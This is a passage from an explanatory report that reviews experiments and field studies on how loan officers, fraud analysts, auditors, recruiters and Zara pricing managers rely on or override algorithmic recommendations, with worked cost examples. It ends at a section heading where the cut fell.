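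However, this was a hard test. Everyone saw the same model, so its accuracy varied between participants mostly by chance, depending on which 40 loans they got. Only the feedback group saw any outcomes, so the others had almost no information for judging the model's accuracy. Loan officers are often in a similar position, since a default may come months after they approve the loan.

### When a score gives risk more weight

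A lender may have aims besides avoiding defaults. A government loan programme, for example, may exist to help people whom banks turn down. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether showing people a risk score changes how they balance such aims. They asked 1,100 lay people to consider applications for government home improvement loans, and explained that the programme had to both limit defaults and support low-income applicants.

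Some participants estimated default risk, while others approved or rejected applications. Half of each group saw a model's prediction. The researchers kept the two tasks separate because estimating risk might make people think more about it. They used the average estimate for each applicant to approximate how risky that applicant seemed to the participants making the decisions.

| | No prediction | Prediction shown |
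|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of default risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Chance of rejection at an estimated risk of 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% |

The prediction made applicants look much safer, but people rejected about as many as before. In Green and Chen's simulation, rejections would have fallen to about 15% if the prediction had changed only people's estimates of risk. They conclude that seeing a score made participants more averse to risk. In their fitted model, people who saw the prediction treated a 30% risk about as harshly as others treated a 45% risk. Participants didn't seem to notice this, and afterwards expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

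Another possible explanation is that people without a prediction had no clear idea of what 38.5% meant. They may have ranked applicants and rejected the worst fifth or so, but given inflated numbers when asked for a percentage. The prediction would then have corrected their numbers without changing their idea of an acceptable borrower. The increase in apparent caution, about 15 points at a risk of 30%, is almost the same as the average fall in estimates, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

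On either explanation, showing staff lower and more accurate risk estimates may not lead them to approve more people. If the people running a programme want to help more low-income applicants, they should set the cut-off accordingly or show staff the benefit of a loan beside its risk.

### From lay people to loan officers

Green and Chen give two reasons to expect professionals to behave similarly. Earlier studies found that financial professionals also respond to reminders of risk and are at least as averse to losses as lay people. In earlier experiments on bail, lay people responded to risk scores in much the same way as judges.

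But some of the findings from lay participants probably depend on their inexperience. A loan officer is likely to know roughly how many borrowers default, so a model can't help her as much by correcting her estimate. She may also have a lending target, a written cut-off and a chance to phone the applicant. In a Colombian trial, committees with a credit score issued loans on about the same share of applications as committees without one. This resembles the lay result, but nobody recorded how risky the committees thought the borrowers were, so the trial can't show whether the score changed the weight they gave to risk.

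The experiments with laypeople are most useful for warning banks about designs they should test on their own staff. They are poor evidence of how much human review improves lending, because participants saw only facts that the model had already used. An experiment with bank and personnel staff offers more direct evidence on discrimination.

### Telling knowledge from inconsistency and bias

When a loan officer overrides a score, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is private information, which is the best argument for allowing overrides, or inconsistency and bias, which are the best arguments against them. When several suppliers with the slider dealt with the same customer in the same month, their adjustments varied widely. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that suppliers were using private information, because public information should have moved them all in the same direction,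 but suppliers who were guessing would also have disagreed.

A bank can measure inconsistency by giving the same complete file to several officers without telling them. Any disagreement then can't come from private information, although it may reflect different views of acceptable risk. The bank should also record each officer's estimate and reasons before she sees the score. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) offers a simple way to do so. The study asked lay participants to name the three features that most influenced their decision, both before and after they saw the AI's advice. An officer could also add anything that was not in the file, and the bank could later compare this with repayment.

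Bias needs a separate check, because people can respond differently to the same score depending on whom it describes. In the bail half of Green and Chen's first experiment, one group of 200 lay participants saw a risk prediction with each case. When the prediction was higher than the usual estimate of people who saw none, participants moved about 50% of the way towards it for black defendants and 12% for white defendants. In another group, who gave their own estimate before seeing the prediction, the gap was 7 percentage points instead of 38. The loan data did not include race, so the experiment can't show whether the same happens in lending.

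The hardest overrides to check are those where the officer refuses an applicant the model would accept. Under US model-risk guidance, banks were supposed to track the results of overrides, but a refused loan has no result. A bank could approve a random sample of these applicants anyway. Suppose it approves 100 applicants to whom the model gives a 6% risk of default. If about 6 default, the officers had been turning away good customers. If about 20 default, the officers had noticed risks that the model's estimate didn't reflect. With the earlier lender's figures of €1,000 profit on a good loan and €9,000 lost on a default, the bank would make about €40,000 in the first case and lose about €100,000 in the second.

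## Fraud analysts and auditors

Like a loan officer, a fraud analyst learns about only some of her mistakes. The retailer usually finds out when she approves a purchase made with a stolen card, because the cardholder disputes the charge, but it may never know that she blocked an honest customer. She usually decides in about a minute, though, so the cost of her time matters more than for a loan.

### What a review costs

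*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer divides fraud review between a model and human analysts. The model gives each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves purchases that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejects those above 617, another 3%. Analysts review the rest, plus some others that trigger the retailer's own rules. They see the addresses, the items, the device and the card's history. They can approve the purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

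Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the cost of each outcome from the retailer's data and conversations with its analysts:

- Approving a fraud costs three times the value of the purchase, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a fee and may attract more fraud.
- Declining an honest customer costs 0.8 times the value. There is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth three times as much (0.5 + 0.1 × 3).
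- Escalating takes ten more minutes, after which they assume the senior analyst gets the answer right.

Under the threshold rule given earlier, an analyst should decline a purchase if she thinks the risk of fraud is above 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 3), or 21%.

When costs are this unequal, a more accurate reviewer can save less money than a less accurate one. Suppose analysts review 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Approving all 100 would cost the retailer 15 × $300 = $4,500, and the last column shows how much of that each reviewer saves.

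| | Frauds caught | Honest customers blocked | Accuracy | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 8 | 12 | 81% | $1,440 |
| Reviewer B | 6 | 7 | 84% | $1,240 |
| Nobody (approve everything) | 0 | 0 | 85% | $0 |

Reviewer B blocks five fewer honest customers than Reviewer A, which saves $400, but misses two more frauds, which costs $600. Accuracy is highest when there is no review.

### Two experiments with the same three analysts

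Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether explanations help analysts use a fraud score. Three professional analysts reviewed real purchases from the retailer's middle band. They first saw only the purchase details, then the details with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that most affected the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Three common methods (SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) produced these lists.

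Half of the purchases were fraudulent, far more than in reality, and the analysts could only approve or decline them. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with the same analysts and new purchases. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate, used 500 purchases per condition instead of 200 or 300, and measured money as well as accuracy. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the number of cents in the price.

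| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
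| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

"Revenue lost" is the share of possible revenue, including future purchases, that wrong decisions cost the retailer.

In 2021, the score made analysts faster, but their accuracy was no better than chance. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, though the improvement was not statistically significant. In 2022, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate but had no detectable effect on revenue. Explanations had no detectable benefit, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower than they were with the score alone. As in the worked example, analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition but the lowest revenue, although the difference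 in revenue could be due to chance.

### Why the verdict changed

The mix of purchases accounts for part of the change. If the analysts in 2021 had caught frauds and blocked honest customers at the same rates as they did in the study, but in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with purchase details only, 72% with the score, and 78–80% with explanations. Explanations look worse than no AI in the artificial sample and slightly better in a realistic one, even if the analysts behave the same way in both.

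This doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. One possibility is chance, because only 200 purchases were reviewed in each of the two conditions and the evidence for the drop in accuracy was fairly weak (*p* = 0.08). The unusual amount of fraud may also have confused analysts who were used to approving most purchases.

In both experiments, the analysts went through the main stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the speed they gained when the score appeared. It can't easily explain why they slowed down again when explanations appeared. They were faster with random features, shown near the end, than with SHAP, the first type of explanation they saw. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then.

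Analysts' confidence was a poor guide to whether explanations helped. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with purchase details only, 24% with the score, and 27–36% with real explanations. Yet they did not escalate significantly fewer purchases with explanations than with the score alone. They also rated the information as much worse when the explanations were fake, but their decisions were similar in quality to those they made with real explanations.

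One analyst said in an interview that they had stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another checked explanations carefully against the data. Some caution was reasonable, because the explanation depended heavily on the method. Jesus and colleagues found that LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their listed features when explaining the same scores.

These results come from only three analysts, although no others were available at the partner organisation. The analysts also received no feedback during the experiments. In their normal job they get regular performance reviews and examples of their mistakes, so they might eventually learn when an explanation is useful.

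### Is faster review worth it?

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced business value because they slowed analysts down without improving decisions. But that time is worth little compared with the money at stake. The score saved 28 seconds per purchase in 2022. About 22 of those seconds came from a fall in escalations from 5.9% of purchases to 2.2%, at ten minutes per escalation. If an analyst's time costs $30 an hour, 28 seconds is worth about 23 cents.

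For purchases that average $100, one percentage point of lost revenue is worth about $3.40 per review. The gap of 2.7 points between LIME and the score alone, worth about $9 per review, was not statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out effects on revenue, good or bad, that are much larger than the value of the time. Speed matters more when a retailer has too few analysts to get through the queue, as it might during Black Friday sales.

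The low catch rates also matter for planning. *DKFraudNet*, a paper on detecting fraudulent users, judges a model by the share of users that staff must review to find a given share of the fraud. This measure counts every fraudulent user they review as caught. The retailer's analysts caught fewer than half of the frauds they reviewed. If a model sent 80% of frauds to such analysts, they would stop fewer than 40% of all frauds.

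### Deciding which analyst gets which case

The retailer sends purchases to people when the model's score is neither high nor low, without considering whether they will do better than the model. Learning to defer is a method that estimates this for each case and each analyst. It extends the idea of dividing scans between an AI and a radiologist to a whole team. The version that Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai works as follows:

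1. A model learns from past cases how likely a new case is to be fraudulent.
2. Another model learns from records of who reviewed each case, what they decided and whether they were right. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about the new case.
3. A program assigns a batch of cases to the analysts and the fraud model so that the expected cost of errors is as low as possible, without giving anyone more cases than they can handle.

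An analyst's expected cost on a case is

λ × (chance that she blocks an honest customer) + (chance that she passes a fraud),

where λ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed fraud.

Because each analyst can take only so many cases, a case shouldn't always go to the best analyst for it. Suppose that Ana and Ben can each take one more case. On the first case, the expected cost of errors is $10 for Ana and $12 for Ben. On the second, it is $10 for Ana and $30 for Ben. A program that assigns each case in turn to the best available analyst will give the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for a total expected cost of $40. Swapping the two assignments would reduce the total to $22.

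### What FiFAR showed

Testing this method properly requires many analysts' decisions on the same cases, which companies rarely collect. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) therefore simulates 50 fraud analysts reviewing applications to open a bank account, taken from a synthetic dataset modelled on real applications. It counts a missed fraud about 19 times as much as a false alarm. It also varies the batch size, the share of cases people can review, the number of absent analysts and the kind of analyst on the team.

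The table compares random assignment with the program that minimises the predicted cost for a whole batch. Lower numbers are better, and each missed fraud adds 1 to the cost. The fraud model alone scored 918.

| Simulated team | Random assignment | Assignment by predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Strongly swayed by the model's score | 813–816 | 783–810 |
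| Relies on few features | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Random assignment worked better for the mixed and standard teams than assignment based on the analysts' predicted errors. Predicting errors helped only with teams whose behaviour followed simpler patterns. Alves and colleagues suggest that the program had too few frauds to learn from, since it needs examples of each analyst catching and missing them.

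Every team did better than the fraud model alone, but this was largely due to the study's design, because the researchers made only some of the analysts worse than the model. A more informative result is that, although all the teams had similar overall accuracy, analysts who were strongly swayed by the model's score helped least, presumably because they tended to make the same mistakes as the model. Showing analysts the score may therefore reduce the benefit of sending them cases.

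The 2024 version did better, reducing the cost of errors by between 1% and 19% compared with random assignment in tests with teams of nine simulated analysts. The improvement was clear in five of six scenarios. This shows that the method can work when analysts' errors follow patterns it can learn, but it doesn't show that real analysts' errors follow such patterns.

A company would also need reliable records. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that learning to defer often requires human predictions for every past case, or correct answers that don't depend on the people being modelled. The 2024 version needs only one analyst's decision per case, which solves the first problem, but the second remains whenever an analyst blocks a payment and nobody finds out whether it was legitimate.

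The method can also make good analysts look bad. If the program sends the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, she will make more mistakes than colleagues who get easy ones. Alves and colleagues propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging the analysts' performance on those. Those cases would also show whether the program's estimates of each analyst were still accurate.

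A fraudster who worked out how the program assigns cases could design an application to reach a weak reviewer. In *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil studies attacks on such systems and defences against them.

### When an AI contradicts an auditor's client

Auditors use AI advice differently, to check management's estimates. A bank's management might estimate that it will lose $100 million on bad loans. The auditor gets an independent estimate, traditionally from a human specialist, and proposes an adjustment to the bank's accounts if the two differ too much. Audit firms want AI to do some of the specialist's work. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) reports that KPMG, for example, has been developing a system to evaluate the grades that banks give to commercial loans.

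In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. Some auditors believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system, and others believed it came from a human specialist. The researchers also varied whether the client had based its estimate on relatively objective or subjective inputs. Auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from the AI, particularly when the client's inputs were objective.

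The size of the adjustment an auditor proposes shows how much the auditor relies on the independent estimate. If the bank estimates its losses at $100 million and the independent estimate is $130 million, an auditor who fully accepts the independent estimate will propose a $30 million adjustment. An auditor who proposes $20 million when the estimate comes from a specialist, but $12 million when it comes from an AI, is relying less on the AI.

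Commerford and colleagues interpret their result as algorithm aversion. The result is good evidence that professionals can treat advice differently because of its source. But it doesn't show that the auditors relied too little on the AI, because they may instead have given the specialist too much weight.

The physicians who read chest X-rays with advice labelled as an AI's or a radiologist's were about equally accurate with either label. Auditors may respond differently to the two sources because they have to defend an adjustment to a client who disputes it. An auditor may find it easier to cite a colleague who can answer questions, especially if the client can point to objective data. Another explanation, from Commerford and Holman, is that auditors use the source as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking carefully about the evidence. If so, the gap between their responses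 to AI and human advice should shrink when they examine the estimate more closely.

How a firm describes its AI's ability to adapt may also influence both trust and reliance. Gies College of Business (2025) reports this finding from a newer study by Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla, two of the researchers behind the 2022 experiment.

When auditors discount evidence that contradicts the client, the accounts stay closer to what management wanted, which is a risk for investors if the AI is right. An audit firm could test whether it is right by repeating the experiment with old estimates for which the actual losses are now known, and checking which adjustments come closer to them.

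## Recruiters and managers choosing whom to hire

Employers, like lenders, rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so it is hard to tell whether a manager who hires against a tool's advice had information the tool lacked or made a mistake.

### Managers who overrule a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied the records of 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm based on the performance of earlier recruits rated each applicant green, yellow or red. HR managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked.

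The test contained useful information. Firms introduced it at different sites at different times, and people hired with it stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it. The difference matters because the typical recruit leaves after 99 days, several weeks of which are spent in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues say a manager makes an exception when she hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one does. Her exception rate is

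(yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) ÷ the largest number of exceptions possible.

Suppose 10 green and 10 yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. She has made six exceptions, one for each green applicant she passed over for the yellow. Hiring five yellows would have produced the maximum of 50 exceptions (5 × 10), so her exception rate is 6/50, or 12%. Dividing by the maximum makes it possible to compare managers who had different applicants to choose from. The average rate was 22%.

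Managers who more often overruled the test made worse hires. Among 445 managers, an exception rate about 10 percentage points higher went with 6% shorter job tenure, even when comparing managers at the same site with similar applicants. This suggests that managers did not overrule the test only when they knew better, because then those who did so more often should have made better hires.

Nobody had randomly given some managers more discretion than others, so Hoffman and colleagues tested several other explanations:

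- **Refused offers.** The records show hires but not offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made exceptions. But the result also held where there were at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this less likely.
- **Weak green applicants.** Managers may have had good reasons to reject particular greens. But greens who were passed over and hired in a later month stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. They stayed about 14% longer than reds chosen ahead of them.
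- **Differences between sites.** The test might have been less useful at sites where managers often ignored it. In fact, the colours predicted tenure at those sites too.
- **Productivity.** Managers may have preferred fast workers who would leave sooner. In the six firms with data on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

The comparison with passed-over greens is weaker than it looks, because it includes only those whom a firm later hired. They were probably the best of those passed over, and the managers may have been right to reject the rest.

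Together, these checks make it likely that many exceptions were mistakes, but they don't show that managers should have no discretion. These managers were filling simple jobs and generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. By contrast, the suppliers who adjusted credit lines with a slider dealt with their customers directly, and their overrides helped. Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' judgement to be more useful in skilled jobs. For simple jobs, they suggest limiting the discretion of managers who make the most exceptions, or giving managers more feedback on their hires.

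### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Managers who overrule a good tool too often lose some of its benefit. But Dell'Acqua warns in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people may stop paying attention if a tool is very good.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to read 44 applications each for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey, so each decision had a right answer. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications. The results cover the other 32, on which they got no feedback.

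| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Decisions that followed the AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – | 20 |
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than the others. They were also about one percentage point more accurate than recruiters with the 85% AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). Their advantage was clearer on a score that took recruiters' confidence into account (*p* of about 0.05).

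Recruiters with the better AI spent almost as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and opened about as many sections of it, although the paper's title suggests that the better AI made them inattentive. Recruiters with the weaker AI were the unusual group, because they took extra time.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the study, Collins (2024) considers the comparison with the AI alone more important. The better AI was right 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. They overrode it in about 26 cases out of 100. By the override rule, they must have corrected about 8 errors and discarded about 18 right answers. Recruiters who had accepted every recommendation without reading anything would have scored 11 points higher. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost always right overrode it about 15% of the time. Both results look like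 underreliance.

If recruiters followed the weaker AI only 53% of the time and still got 75% right, the same arithmetic implies that they corrected about 24 of its 25 errors in every 100 cases. That is very unlikely for people who are right 72% of the time without AI, so the 53% figure may not be reliable.

Collins also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, recruiters read that the better AI had made "a few mistakes" or that the weaker one had made "some mistakes", and such wording could have caused the extra care. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident that the difference in time would.

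### When a better tool could make decisions worse

Dell'Acqua's argument could still be right in other jobs. In his mathematical model, a recruiter sees the AI's output and assigns some probability to the candidate being good. She can go with the more likely answer, or make an effort that always reveals whether the candidate is good. If a right decision is worth 1 to her and the effort reduces her payoff by *C*, she makes the effort only when the probability is between *C* and 1 − *C*.

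Suppose *C* is 0.1, so a recruiter checks a candidate only if her chance of being wrong is above 10%. If an AI leaves her 85% sure about every candidate, she checks them all and gets every decision right. If a better AI leaves her 95% sure, she checks nobody and gets 95% right, so the better AI leads to worse decisions.

This result depends on several conditions:

- Checking has to add something. In the model it always reveals the truth, but the recruiters in the experiment were less accurate than the better AI, so they needed some sign of when it was wrong.
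- The better tool has to reduce checking so much that the lost corrections outnumber the errors it avoids.
- A mistake has to cost the employer more than it costs the recruiter. In the example, checking costs her 0.1 and improves her chance of being right by only 0.05. Skipping the check is sensible for both of them unless the employer loses more from a bad decision than she does.
- The employer has to want a person to decide, and have no better way to keep her attentive.

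The conditions are more likely to hold if a recruiter can phone a former employer than if she only reads the same CV as the AI. Even then, buying a weaker tool would be an odd remedy. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives or more engaging tasks might also keep people attentive, and neither would require the employer to give up accuracy.

### Professionals with a discriminatory AI

An employer may also want a reviewer to prevent discrimination, even when this doesn't make decisions more accurate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals prevent it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan.

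The applicants were members of the public. Job applicants had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. They earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

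Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men and Germans. They were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one, despite the warning.

But they didn't follow either AI very often. When an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. A person can reject much of a biased tool's advice and still pass on some of its bias. Suppose a tool recommends the man in 80 of 100 pairs of equally good applicants. A reviewer who follows it 55% of the time, regardless of whom it recommends, will choose the man in 53 pairs (0.55 × 80 + 0.45 × 20). She removes most of the bias, but only by rejecting the tool's advice almost half the time, whether the advice is good or bad.

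The professionals also had a financial reason not to correct the generic AI. Following either AI would have earned most of them more than their own choices did, and nobody lost money for discriminating. They were in a similar position to the HR manager Sterz and colleagues describe, who must both pick the best candidates and correct unfairness. Real employers also reward performance, so the pressure is realistic. But the experiment can't show how the professionals would have behaved if their employer had made preventing discrimination part of the job.

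Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that such an instruction could matter. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Many of their reasons for trusting their own judgement concerned an applicant's particular circumstances and "soft" qualities. They could not consider these in the experiment, because they and the AI saw the same facts.

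### Screening CVs with a racially biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues found much stronger reliance among 528 US online participants, who were not selected for recruiting experience. For each of four jobs, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, of whom two were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

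Participants judged the first job without AI. For the other three, a simulated AI recommended two candidates, with no, moderate or severe racial bias. The moderate level came from tests of real language models. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as computer systems analyst.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
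|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and corrected its severe bias only slightly. A low opinion of the AI gave limited protection. When the AI strongly favoured non-white candidates, people who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs than when they had no AI. As in several medical experiments, people's opinions of a tool were a poor predictor of whether they followed it.

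What participants could see helps explain their behaviour. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so accepting the AI's choice did not mean hiring someone worse. Each participant saw severely biased advice for only one job. If an unbiased tool picked two of the four at random, both would belong to the same group a third of the time, so one such recommendation is weak evidence of bias, although the same recommendation across hundreds of jobs would do serious harm.

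The similarity between the candidates may also explain why the online participants followed the AI so much more than the HR and banking staff did. The professionals could choose based on differences in education or interview score, whereas the online participants had little besides the recommendation to tell the candidates apart.

About half the participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in training. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias dropped 13% when participants took the test first.

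The paper supports a more modest claim, that taking the test first was associated with fewer stereotyped choices, such as choosing white candidates for high-status jobs, with a shift of about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons behind it was. The estimate also combines choices made with and without biased advice, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist a biased AI. People's test scores did not help predict their choices. Any effect the test had may have come from reminding people about stereotypes.

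### Letting AI gather the information

These experiments gave people a recommendation to accept or reject. An employer can also use AI to collect information and leave the evaluation to recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel tested this in a field experiment with 70,000 applicants, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, along with standardised test results, and decided whom to hire.

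AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18%, and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%. The last two increases are nearly equal, so people hired after an AI interview must have been about as likely as other hires to stay for the first month. Recruiters therefore filled more jobs with no sign of worse matches in that time. The experiment doesn't show whether recruiters would notice bad advice.

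In *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, an AI tool assesses some applicants' CVs before recruiters make the final review. The trial will measure how this changes who gets selected and how well the people selected do at work.

### What each role needs to see

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, lists time, authority and information as conditions for human review, much as Sterz and colleagues do. The information people need depends on the role.

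A manager who may overrule a hiring test needs to know how the people she hired despite lower ratings turned out compared with those she passed over. An employer could occasionally choose at random between the manager's pick and the higher-rated applicant she wants to reject, much as a bank can approve a random sample of the borrowers its officers would refuse. If, over many such choices, her picks stayed no longer and worked no better than the higher-rated applicants, she would have good reason to overrule the test less often.

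A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 200 ranked applicants can reject weak ones among them, but she won't see a strong applicant ranked 150th. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a partial remedy at the job site Jobindex, where recruiters add candidates from their own searches to those the AI recommends. An employer could also mix a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants into the recruiter's pile without showing their rank. If the recruiter wanted to interview them as often as the top 20, the employer would have reason to doubt the ranking or her judgement, and interviews could help show which was wrong.

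A reviewer who approves recommendations one at a time can check that a candidate has the required licence, but she can hardly detect discrimination. Suppose equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply. Even a tool that treats them alike will choose at least 12 men in 20 selections about a quarter of the time, but at least 120 men in 200 selections less than 1% of the time. Someone therefore has to count selections across many vacancies, especially with tools that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

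Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so an uneven count is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination. An employer can then run the same CVs through the tool with different names and see whether the ranking changes. The person who sees the results also needs the authority to stop using the tool, because the professionals in the European experiment were reluctant to challenge their employers.

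## Store managers overriding recommended prices and orders

Retailers can learn more from overrides than employers can from overrides in hiring. Software recommends thousands of prices and stock levels, the same system records what managers did instead, and sales figures arrive within days. Retailers can't see what would have happened at a price the manager rejected, so the best evidence comes from experiments that vary who decides, for example by following the software in some stores and managers in others. Such experiments would be harder to justify with patients or job applicants.

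### Clearance prices at Zara

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied 374,366 pricing decisions made at the Spanish fashion chain Zara between 2010 and 2013. Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and one manager sets the prices for a whole country. Every week, software forecasts demand and recommends a price for each category, a set of products that must share a price. The manager can change the price, and the software then recalculates the expected revenue.

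In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' pay also rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations willingly. In the winter sale of 2010, they often didn't:

| Stores in the country | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by Zara | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchises | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

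The software's median recommendation was to leave the price alone, but the managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace this difference to the rule managers used before they had the software. Managers would divide the remaining stock by weekly sales and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale.

Suppose a manager has 100 coats left at €60, sells 15 a week and has four weeks to go. The coats would last almost seven weeks at that rate, so under the old rule she would cut the price. If she cuts it to €30 and sells all 100, she takes in €3,000. If she leaves it at €60, she sells only 60 coats but takes in €3,600. The software is designed to achieve the higher revenue, but a manager who sees 40 unsold coats may feel that she has failed.

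In the records, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the recommendation for each extra week that the stock would last, which is consistent with worry about leftover stock. The effect is modest, so this worry probably explains only some of the overrides.

Workload may explain other overrides. Once two categories reach the same price, Zara's rules keep them together for the rest of the sale, so a manager can reduce her later work by giving them the same price early. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers overrode the software more often when they had more categories to price. Franchise managers with more categories overrode it slightly less often, perhaps because they were more willing to leave a complicated job to the software.

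The study did not directly test whether each override lost money. The pilot suggests that the recommendations were better on average, but a manager who overrode one may have known something the software missed. The share of recommendations followed is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because managers would have chosen some of those prices anyway. Although the title uses the word "believing", the study measured managers' behavior, not their trust in the software.

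### Two changes to the screen

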